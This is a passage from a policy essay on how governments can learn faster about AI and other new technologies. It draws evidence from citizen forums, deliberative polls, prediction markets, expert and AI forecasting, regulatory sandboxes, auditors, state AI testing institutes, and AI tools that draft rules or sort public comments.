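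Participants at all six sites worried about whether regulation would be effective, and those at five wanted money to go to treating disease before enhancing healthy people. But *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement* points out that these recommendations had no formal link to any policymaker's decision. The participants seem to have noticed this, because by the end they felt more competent to discuss politics but less able to influence it. In Cambridge, by contrast, the council had asked the question and was waiting for the answer.

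### Deliberative polls on AI

A deliberative poll surveys a representative sample of people, gives them balanced briefings, lets them discuss the subject in small groups and question experts with competing views, and then surveys them again. In November 2025, Meta held one with Stanford University about AI glasses, which Meta sells. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) reports how the 319 American participants did on five multiple-choice questions.

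| Question | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| What frontier AI is | 51% | 79% |
| What AI wearables are | 46% | 60% |
| What a language model's "hallucination" is | 38% | 55% |
| How AI models learn | 40% | 47% |
| What kind of data language models use | 12% | 13% |

Participants learned what words mean, but they learned much less about how AI works. The last result is so low that people may have shared a misconception or found the question confusing, and a day or two of discussion did not help.

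Their opinions changed in a fairly coherent way. Opposition to glasses that determine automatically when to record rose from 55 to 73 percent, and support for having no rules on their use in public fell from 36 to 24 percent. At the same time, the share who thought AI had a positive effect on their own lives rose from 38 to 47 percent. A control group answered surveys before and after the event, but the lab published only the group's opinions from before it, so readers cannot check how much of the change would have happened without the event.

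Other deliberative polls suggest that people more readily accept AI for a specific purpose once they know the details. Stanford CDDRL describes one, with a control group, in which participants grew more supportive of using AI in decisions on refugees, welfare-to-work programmes and parole. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports on another, in which 503 Americans and Indians discussed AI agents. They preferred to use agents for low-risk tasks, but were open to medical and financial uses if, for example, the agent had to ask before completing an action.

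The effect on policy is harder to find. In October 2025, 254 people discussed the proposals in Colorado's AI law, which covered software that helps make decisions about jobs, housing and health care (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*). The state rewrote that law in 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the governor had asked a group of industry experts, business representatives and consumer advocates to consider amendments; he could also have asked a panel of citizens.

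California has linked participation more closely to government. In May 2026 it opened an online programme on AI to every resident, and in October it published the participants' priorities. Participants most strongly supported holding companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for safe use, according to *Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026). The state says the results will help guide its policy. But people chose whether to take part, so their priorities may not match those of Californians in general.

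### Why the results differ

The nanotechnology experiment and the forums conflict less than they appear to, because they tested different things. Kahan compared people with different values, while Cobb tested whether the majority at each site pulled the minority towards its view and found little sign that it did. A forum with about seven Republicans could hardly have shown whether the parties were moving apart.

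The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2024) offers slightly better evidence from an earlier forum on chatbots, where gaps between users and non-users generally narrowed. The strongest evidence comes from outside technology. In 2019 James Fishkin, who invented the deliberative poll, and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss subjects such as immigration and health care. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply.

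This might happen for several plausible reasons. Someone who reads two paragraphs on their own has little besides their values to judge by. In a forum, they can ask an expert how likely a danger is, and they hear reasons from people they would normally avoid. If the group has to write recommendations, its members also need to find wording that the others will accept. Paying participants helps too, because few people would otherwise have a reason to read 61 pages about brain implants.

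Selection may explain part of the difference, since people who spend two weekends at a forum are probably more open to persuasion than people who answer a survey. Most citizens will never attend a forum and will learn about a new technology from short texts, usually less balanced than Kahan's, so his result may be the better guide to public debate.

### What polls show

Newsweek cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans said the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, and 74 percent said they did not trust the leaders of AI companies. More than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

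Legislators can learn from figures like these that voters are worried and would probably support a law, but the figures are a poor guide to what it should contain. The 91 percent who favour guardrails could include people who want a ban on superintelligence, others who want an age limit for chatbots and others who want labels on fake videos. Polls also record opinions from people who have barely heard of the subject, as Kahan's survey did. How many people say they have no view depends partly on how the pollster asks.

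### Choosing whom to trust

A defender of representative government could reply that citizens don't need to understand the technical facts if they can pick representatives and experts who do. There is good evidence that such shortcuts can work. In "Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias" (1994), the political scientist Arthur Lupia studied Californians who had voted on five competing measures to reform car insurance. Voters who knew little about the details but knew what the insurance industry wanted voted much like well-informed voters.

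That shortcut depended on knowing where the insurers' interests lay. AI companies' interests are harder to identify, because the companies disagree with each other about regulation and sometimes support laws that bind them. People may then judge experts by their apparent values instead. In Kahan's follow-up experiment, participants read arguments about nanotechnology from fictional experts and tended to side with the one whose values resembled their own, whatever that expert's position. But when experts with values like theirs appeared on both sides, participants with different outlooks disagreed less. A legislature could apply this finding by choosing witnesses so that neither side of a technical dispute is associated with only one party.

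Even a perfect choice of expert will not settle some questions. Mazur (1993), in *The Science Court*, recalls small trials of that procedure in which opposing experts agreed on more than anyone had expected. Nobody could resolve the few claims still in dispute, usually because the data did not exist. Someone still has to make the nonscientific decision about how much risk to accept in the meantime.

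The reply also depends on trustworthy intermediaries being available and recognisable. In a 2020 survey described in The Conversation, fewer than one in ten Americans mostly or very much trusted Congress to look after society's interests as AI developed, and the same was true of Facebook. About 65 percent wanted the public to have a say in how society applies science. Distrust can be a sensible response to bad representatives, but it leaves people with few shortcuts they are willing to use.

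A panel of ordinary citizens might fill some of this gap, because other voters could rely on its judgement without repeating its work. Oregon has tried this with ballot measures since 2010. About two dozen voters study a measure for several days and write a one-page statement for the official voters' guide. Researchers have found that people who read such statements learn from them. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) call for a global citizens' assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, to help set the pace of frontier development. They argue that rivals would slow down together if a witness they all trusted could assure each that the others were slowing down too.

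A global assembly would find it harder to earn the public's trust than the Cambridge board did, because the board's members lived near the laboratories they were judging, and their neighbours knew that the members would share the danger if they were wrong.

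## What trials show about faster ways to make policy

A citizens' panel can judge a question once somebody has asked it, but it gives a government little warning of upcoming developments and does not make a bad rule easier to change. Governments, companies and researchers have now tried several other methods that reformers proposed for those purposes.

### Conditional prediction markets

In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight argues that prices in conditional markets don't show what a bill would do, although McGinnis hoped they would. People with plenty of vitamin D have lower death rates, partly because they are richer and thinner. A bet on a person's survival should therefore cost more if it counts only when that person has high vitamin D, even if the vitamin does nothing.

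A trader on Manifold, a site where people mostly bet play money, turned one of Dynomight's thought experiments into a real market. Coin A would land heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B would always land on the same side, with a 59 percent chance that the side was heads. A day before betting closed, he would reveal which side it was. At the close, he would flip the coin with the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it landed heads, and refund all bets on the other coin.

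Coin A was the slightly better choice at the start, but a contract on coin B was worth far more than 59 cents because its holder could hardly lose money. If B turned out to always land heads, its price would jump, the organiser would flip it and the holder would collect $1. If B turned out to always land tails, its price would collapse, the organiser would flip A instead and the holder would get a refund. Traders bid B up to about 90 cents, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, so anyone who chose by the early prices would have picked the worse coin.

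The economist Robin Hanson, who first proposed governing with such markets, accepts the result but replies in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the bias arises only when new information arrives after the price forms and before the decision. He would have officials announce the moment of decision just beforehand, let people with inside information trade, or make some decisions at random. These remedies should work, but they fit a legislature badly. Debate is meant to bring out new information right up to the vote, and the ten days' notice that McGinnis wanted for important bills would leave time for more to emerge. Letting insiders trade would also let legislators profit from knowing how they will vote.

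Conditional markets also attract few traders, because they tie up money. Suppose a contract costs 50 cents and will pay $1 in five years if a policy works. At 4 percent interest, 50 cents in a savings account would grow to about 61 cents. Buying the contract pays better than saving only if the true chance of success is above 61 percent, so the price could be ten points too low and nobody would have a reason to correct it. An exchange could fix this by paying interest on bets, but a trader who researches a bill that doesn't pass would still get only a refund.

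The best trial of a market that made decisions was about cryptocurrency grants. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* describes a 2025 trial by the organisation, which helps run a group of linked blockchains. A market and the usual grants council each chose five of the same 22 projects. The goal was to find the projects that would attract the most new deposits within 84 days. Two projects were on both lists. The market's five included the worst performer of all, but together they attracted about $32.5 million more than the council's five. Most of that difference came from one project that the council had ranked sixth, one point short of its top five.

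Traders expected the five winners to attract about $239 million, almost eight times the actual figure of about $31 million. They were using play money, so they lost no real money by forecasting too high. The organisers also removed 4,122 suspected bots, leaving 430 forecasters. A council member objected that the council had seen little more than a list of names, and suggested comparing the market with a random choice instead. The trial offers some hope that markets can rank options, but a legislature weighing a rule's benefits against its costs also needs to know the size of the effect, which this market forecast badly.

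### Manipulation

Small bets distorted prediction market prices for at least 60 days in an experiment reported in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* (2025). Rasooly and Rozzi ran the experiment in 817 markets on Manifold. They raised some prices by five percentage points, lowered others by five and left a third group alone, spending no more than about $2 on each change. The ten-point gap between the raised and lowered prices was still about 7.5 points after a week and 5.6 points after 60 days. Most earlier research had found that other traders quickly reverse such distortions.

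These markets were small, with 27 traders on average, and the busier ones were harder to move. Markets were also harder to move when their question appeared on another forecasting site, probably because traders could check a second estimate. But a market on an obscure clause of a chemicals bill would also be small, and a company facing $100 million in compliance costs could afford to spend much more than $2 to move it.

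A trader can also manipulate the event that settles a bet. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found this in very short bets on asset prices at Polymarket, one of the two largest exchanges. Just before a bet settled, traders who held it bought or sold the asset to move the price that decided the outcome. Within weeks of the first press reports, Polymarket began settling these bets on an average price over time, which sharply reduced the problem. A market on policy would need similar protection, since a company might delay reporting accidents until after a bet on safety pays out.

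### Whether legal markets have informed policy

Ordinary prediction markets, which don't depend on a policy being adopted, can be very accurate. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a US Federal Reserve staff paper, compared prices on Kalshi, a large exchange, with standard economic forecasts. The prices were about as accurate as professional forecasters on interest rates five months ahead, and more accurate than the usual consensus on headline inflation. They also change continuously, while the survey of forecasters appears about every six weeks. Diercks and his colleagues think the prices could be useful to policymakers, but the paper doesn't show that anyone has used them to set policy.

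There is little sign that prediction markets are used more widely to make policy. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything?* (2026) reports that sports make up roughly 90 percent of trading on Kalshi, and sports, cryptocurrency and elections over 80 percent on Polymarket. The two exchanges had hosted 1,710 markets on policy outcomes, with $1.42 billion in trades, but almost half of that money was on three questions, including whether the government would shut down. The article's author runs a company that sells AI forecasts, which compete with prediction markets, but he also used to build such markets and wanted them to succeed. He found the markets on tariffs valuable and those on AI too poor to help anyone choose a regulation. Conditional questions on the forecasting site Metaculus had not become popular with decision-makers either.

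The exchanges have political interests. *Kalshi cracks down on insider trading* (Hong, 2026) describes an industry becoming intertwined with the government while President Trump's family looks to expand in it. *Kalshi Is Cozy With Trump* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Kalshi and Polymarket have been hiring Democrats and spending on Democratic campaigns as Congress is expected to investigate betting markets. If legislators relied on market prices, they would depend on companies they also regulate and take money from.

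Prediction markets can speed up learning on questions that many people want to bet on and that will soon have a clear answer, but few questions about a new technology meet both conditions.

### Expert forecasts that events overtook

A government can also ask people to forecast. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American nonprofit, brought together 169 people for a tournament on the largest risks to humanity. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their forecasts on 38 questions settled by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

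Both groups greatly underestimated how well language models would do on three standard tests, and the superforecasters were further off than the experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Superforecasters usually do well by assuming that the world will change slowly, but that is a bad assumption about a fast-changing technology.

A later study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 other forecasters about the danger that AI will help someone start an epidemic. The median expert put the chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3 percent per year, or 1.5 percent if AI gained certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. The median respondent did not expect AI to match the virologists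 until after 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* explains that OpenAI's o3 model had already done so when the researchers checked.

The study was still useful because it asked about remedies as well as dangers. The experts' estimate fell back to 0.4 percent when they assumed safeguards on AI models and mandatory screening of DNA orders. These are opinions about an event too rare to check, but a legislator can learn from them that the experts thought two fairly cheap measures would remove most of the added risk. The experts were also better at identifying the danger than at predicting when it would arrive, so a government could tie its response to a test result instead of a year.

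The Forecasting Research Institute also had people forecast the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices before they came out. Its *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* found that superforecasters did better than the biosecurity experts this time. After seeing how little AI had helped, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk, and their views moved closer together. They said they would worry if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, which they thought would go with a doubling of the risk of an outbreak. Agreeing in advance on what a result would mean is an easy way to shorten the argument afterwards.

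### AI forecasters

AI systems have recently caught up with the best human forecasters. They took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026 (AFP, "Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future", October 2026). In a separate contest on questions from May to August 2026, ten professional forecasters beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie (Ben Wilson, "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results", December 2026). The gap had been 20 points in spring 2025.

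An AI forecaster can estimate the effects of every amendment to a bill overnight, without having to attract traders or hold their money for five years. This could speed up learning more than any market has. But forecasting contests score predictions against what happened, and nobody finds out what a rejected bill would have done. A good contest score is therefore only indirect evidence that a system can compare policies.

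### Regulatory sandboxes

In the usual kind of regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets selected companies try a new product on real customers for a limited time, under supervision and with some rules relaxed. (Acemoglu and Lensman use the term more broadly, for whole sectors adopting a technology freely.) Britain's financial regulator opened the first well-known one in 2016. "Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding," by Giulio Cornelli and colleagues, found that companies raised about 15 percent more capital after entering it than comparable companies that had not entered. Investors evidently liked the sandbox, but the figure does not measure whether customers were safe or whether the regulator learned anything.

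Utah offers a better example of learning. In July 2024 the state opened an office that can relax rules for AI companies while it studies their products, starting with mental health chatbots. The following March, the legislature passed a law on these chatbots, including restrictions on selling users' data. It took effect in May 2025, ten months after the office opened. One case can't show whether the office's work affected the law, but legislators at least had an office that had studied the chatbots.

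Sandboxes can help regulators learn and correct mistakes faster, since they can end a trial without repealing anything. They are suitable only when the possible harms are small and show up quickly. They also bring officials close to the companies they supervise, and an official who has spent a year helping a product succeed may be slow to notice reasons to stop it.

### Sunset and review clauses

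A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This should make mistakes easier to correct, because a bad law expires if nobody acts, but legislators often renew laws with little change. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of September 2001, and sixteen of its surveillance powers were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them briefly and then made fourteen permanent.

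Sunset clauses can also cause good laws to expire. An American law from 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks. It had broad support in both parties, but it lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, during a government shutdown, because Congress failed to renew it in time. A sunset clause forces legislators to decide whether to keep a law but gives them no new evidence, and a deadlocked legislature may not reach a decision.

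A review clause is milder, because the law stays in force while officials reconsider it. But officials may not do the review on time, or at all. The EPA is supposed to review its ozone limit every five years, but after changing the limit in 1997, it didn't finish the next review until 2008. Review clauses probably work better when outsiders can sue over a missed deadline, although the agency may then give priority to the subjects people sue over most persistently.

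### Technical standards

Legislators can state a goal in a law and leave the details to a technical body that updates them. For example, a private American association publishes the National Electrical Code, which committees of engineers, manufacturers, electricians and inspectors revise every three years. Most states then adopt it, so legislators don't have to vote on details such as kitchen wiring. This approach speeds up corrections where experts have worked on a subject for a century and broadly agree about it. Without that experience and agreement, writing standards can take longer, as it has for the EU's AI Act, whose standards are late.

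Delegation can also go badly wrong. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, partly because they knew the aircraft best. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Congressional investigators later found that Boeing had withheld important information about the flight-control software and that the agency had supervised the company poorly. An AI regulator would also be tempted to rely on company employees, because most of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

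### Default rules for missed deadlines

Agencies often miss deadlines because nothing happens when they do. In 1985 two American research groups, the Environmental and Energy Study Institute and the Environmental Law Institute, reported that the EPA had met only about 14 percent of the deadlines set by Congress.

Congress had tried something stronger in 1984, when it passed a law that banned companies, in stages, from putting untreated hazardous waste in the ground unless the EPA set treatment standards by fixed dates. This kind of default, which lawyers call a hammer, put pressure on industry as well as the agency, because companies that would normally have fought a new rule needed one to stay in business. The EPA issued its first standards, for solvents and dioxins, a day before the deadline in November 1986, and the last on the final day, May 8, 1990. For two deadlines in between, the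 default was only a milder set of restrictions, and the EPA left many of those wastes until later, which is some evidence that the severity of the default mattered.

The hammers clearly sped up action, but the resulting rules were not always sound. In 1992 a federal court threw out part of the 1990 rule, and the dispute continued until Congress amended the law in 1996. An agency facing a deadline may skip analysis that it then has to do after a lawsuit.

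Kornbluh (2026), who argues for much stricter regulation in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, proposes the same device for AI. A default that banned the release of new frontier models until testing standards existed would give developers strong reasons both to help finish the standards and to lobby against the default. A hammer works only if the legislature is willing to let it take effect, and legislators postponed the EU's fixed date for its duties on high-risk AI, which had worked much like one.

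### Soft law

Marchant's answer to the pacing problem is mostly soft law, such as codes and voluntary standards. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (Carnegie Council, 2021), he argues that these are easier to try out, change and abandon than statutes, and that they can cross borders. He and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft law programmes for AI, and about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring compliance.

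The programmes that worked best had some indirect means of enforcement and seemed legitimate to the people they covered. Marchant's example is stem cell research, where leading journals will publish only scientists who follow agreed standards. Courts can also hold a company liable for ignoring an established code, and insurers can refuse to cover that company. He concedes that AI is harder, since following a good code may mean giving up profitable practices. He also overstates the failure of binding law when he says that the United States had none specific to nanotechnology. The EPA's reporting rule had been in force since 2017. The voluntary scheme before it drew a weak response, which is also a reason for caution about soft law.

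In "Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?" (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on how well they had kept commitments made from 2023 onward. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. Companies did worst at protecting models from theft, where 11 scored zero. The researchers counted only what companies had disclosed, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security secret, so some probably did more than their scores suggest.

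Companies can also keep a promise without reducing risk. According to Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, the second *International AI Safety Report* found limited evidence that companies' safety frameworks work in practice, and wide variation in what they cover. Soft law's clearest achievement in AI may be to provide a first draft of binding law. Companies had been publishing safety plans voluntarily for about two years when California made them compulsory for large developers. Soft law can therefore improve both action speed and correction speed, but companies can weaken a promise as easily as they can strengthen it.

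### Auditors

Many proposals for AI, including the White House accord of September 2026, rely on outside auditors. The best evidence on auditors comes from an experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo and colleagues describe in "Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors" (2013). Normally each factory chose and paid the auditor that measured its pollution, and auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. The assigned auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

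Smoke is easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, but auditors face much the same incentives in both cases. Who chooses and pays the auditor may matter more than how often audits happen. Kornbluh favours having the government assign the testers, which would copy the part of the Gujarat experiment that made auditors independent of the companies they inspected.

### State testing institutes

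Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It hired researchers from leading AI companies, and by the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says its testers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time testers needed to defeat the protections against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to over seven hours between two models released six months apart.

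This is probably the most that any government has sped up its learning about AI, because officials could see some of the results before the public could use the models. The institute did this without legal power to demand a model or delay a release. Companies could decide what to share and for how long, so the institute depended on their goodwill and had a reason to be tactful about them.

The American counterpart began around the same time and worked with the British one on tests of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024. The government has since renamed it twice, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Kornbluh puts its budget at about $10 million a year, compared with the $2.1 billion the FDA spends on overseeing drugs. Its tests are voluntary and secret. It makes sense to keep a method of building a weapon secret, but secrecy also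 means voters cannot tell whether the centre found a danger and officials ignored it.

### AI that drafts rules

In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it revealed afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. His colleagues could read the text and vote on it as usual, but they couldn't ask about the drafting because they didn't know ChatGPT had done it.

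In July 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that the US housing department had used an AI tool to review more than 1,000 sections of its regulations in under two weeks, looking for rules to repeal. An employee said the tool had made several errors, including flagging correctly written rules as inconsistent with the law. A tool like this could help agencies correct old rules much faster, since they rarely have the staff to reread them. But someone with legal knowledge still has to check each suggestion, and officials in a hurry to deregulate may skip that step.

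GAO found that managers' priorities and the amount of review affect how long a rule takes, so faster drafting would also save less time than it seems to.

### AI that reads comments, and AI that writes them

AI can help officials read what the public sends them. In a 2025 trial, the British government's tool Consult sorted more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes, and officials found the results nearly identical to those of human analysts. *California Sees Ways AI Can Support Policymaking* (Weinberg, 2026) describes similar work in the United States. California used AI to analyse over a thousand detailed responses from residents after the Los Angeles fires of 2025, and the city of Fort Collins, Colorado, used it on more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. In a later California project, officials could trace each recommendation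 back to the comments behind it, which lets people check a summary. Weinberg is enthusiastic about this work, but his organisation is a partner in the Californian programme.

The same technology can also write the comments. Weinberg reports that at least 20,000 AI-generated comments reached southern California's air pollution authority while it was considering a plan to phase out gas appliances, and that they appear to have contributed to its decision to drop the plan. A bill in the state senate would exclude AI systems from the legal definition of "member of the public", but officials have no reliable way to tell which comments a person wrote. In 2019 a Harvard student, Max Weiss, submitted 1,001 machine-written comments about an Idaho health programme to a federal website. They made up more than half of the total, and volunteers could not distinguish them from real ones. Weiss then told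 the government and withdrew them.

Fake participation was a problem before chatbots. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on American internet rules in 2017 were fake, and that broadband companies had funded a campaign behind millions of them. AI makes each fake comment different, so officials can no longer catch them by looking for copies. One defence is to weigh arguments instead of counting comments, as American agencies are already supposed to do. An AI summary can help by reducing 20,000 repetitive comments to the three points they make. Elected politicians will find it harder to set the numbers aside, because they have good reason to care how many people are angry.

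AI may also help people agree on a statement of their views. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this with more than 5,000 British participants in "AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation" (2024). Small groups gave their opinions on disputed subjects, and an AI system drafted statements that the whole group might endorse, then revised them after criticism. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time, and the groups ended up less divided. The system did not check whether the statements were true, so a group could quickly agree on a mistaken account of a technology unless someone had given its members the facts first.
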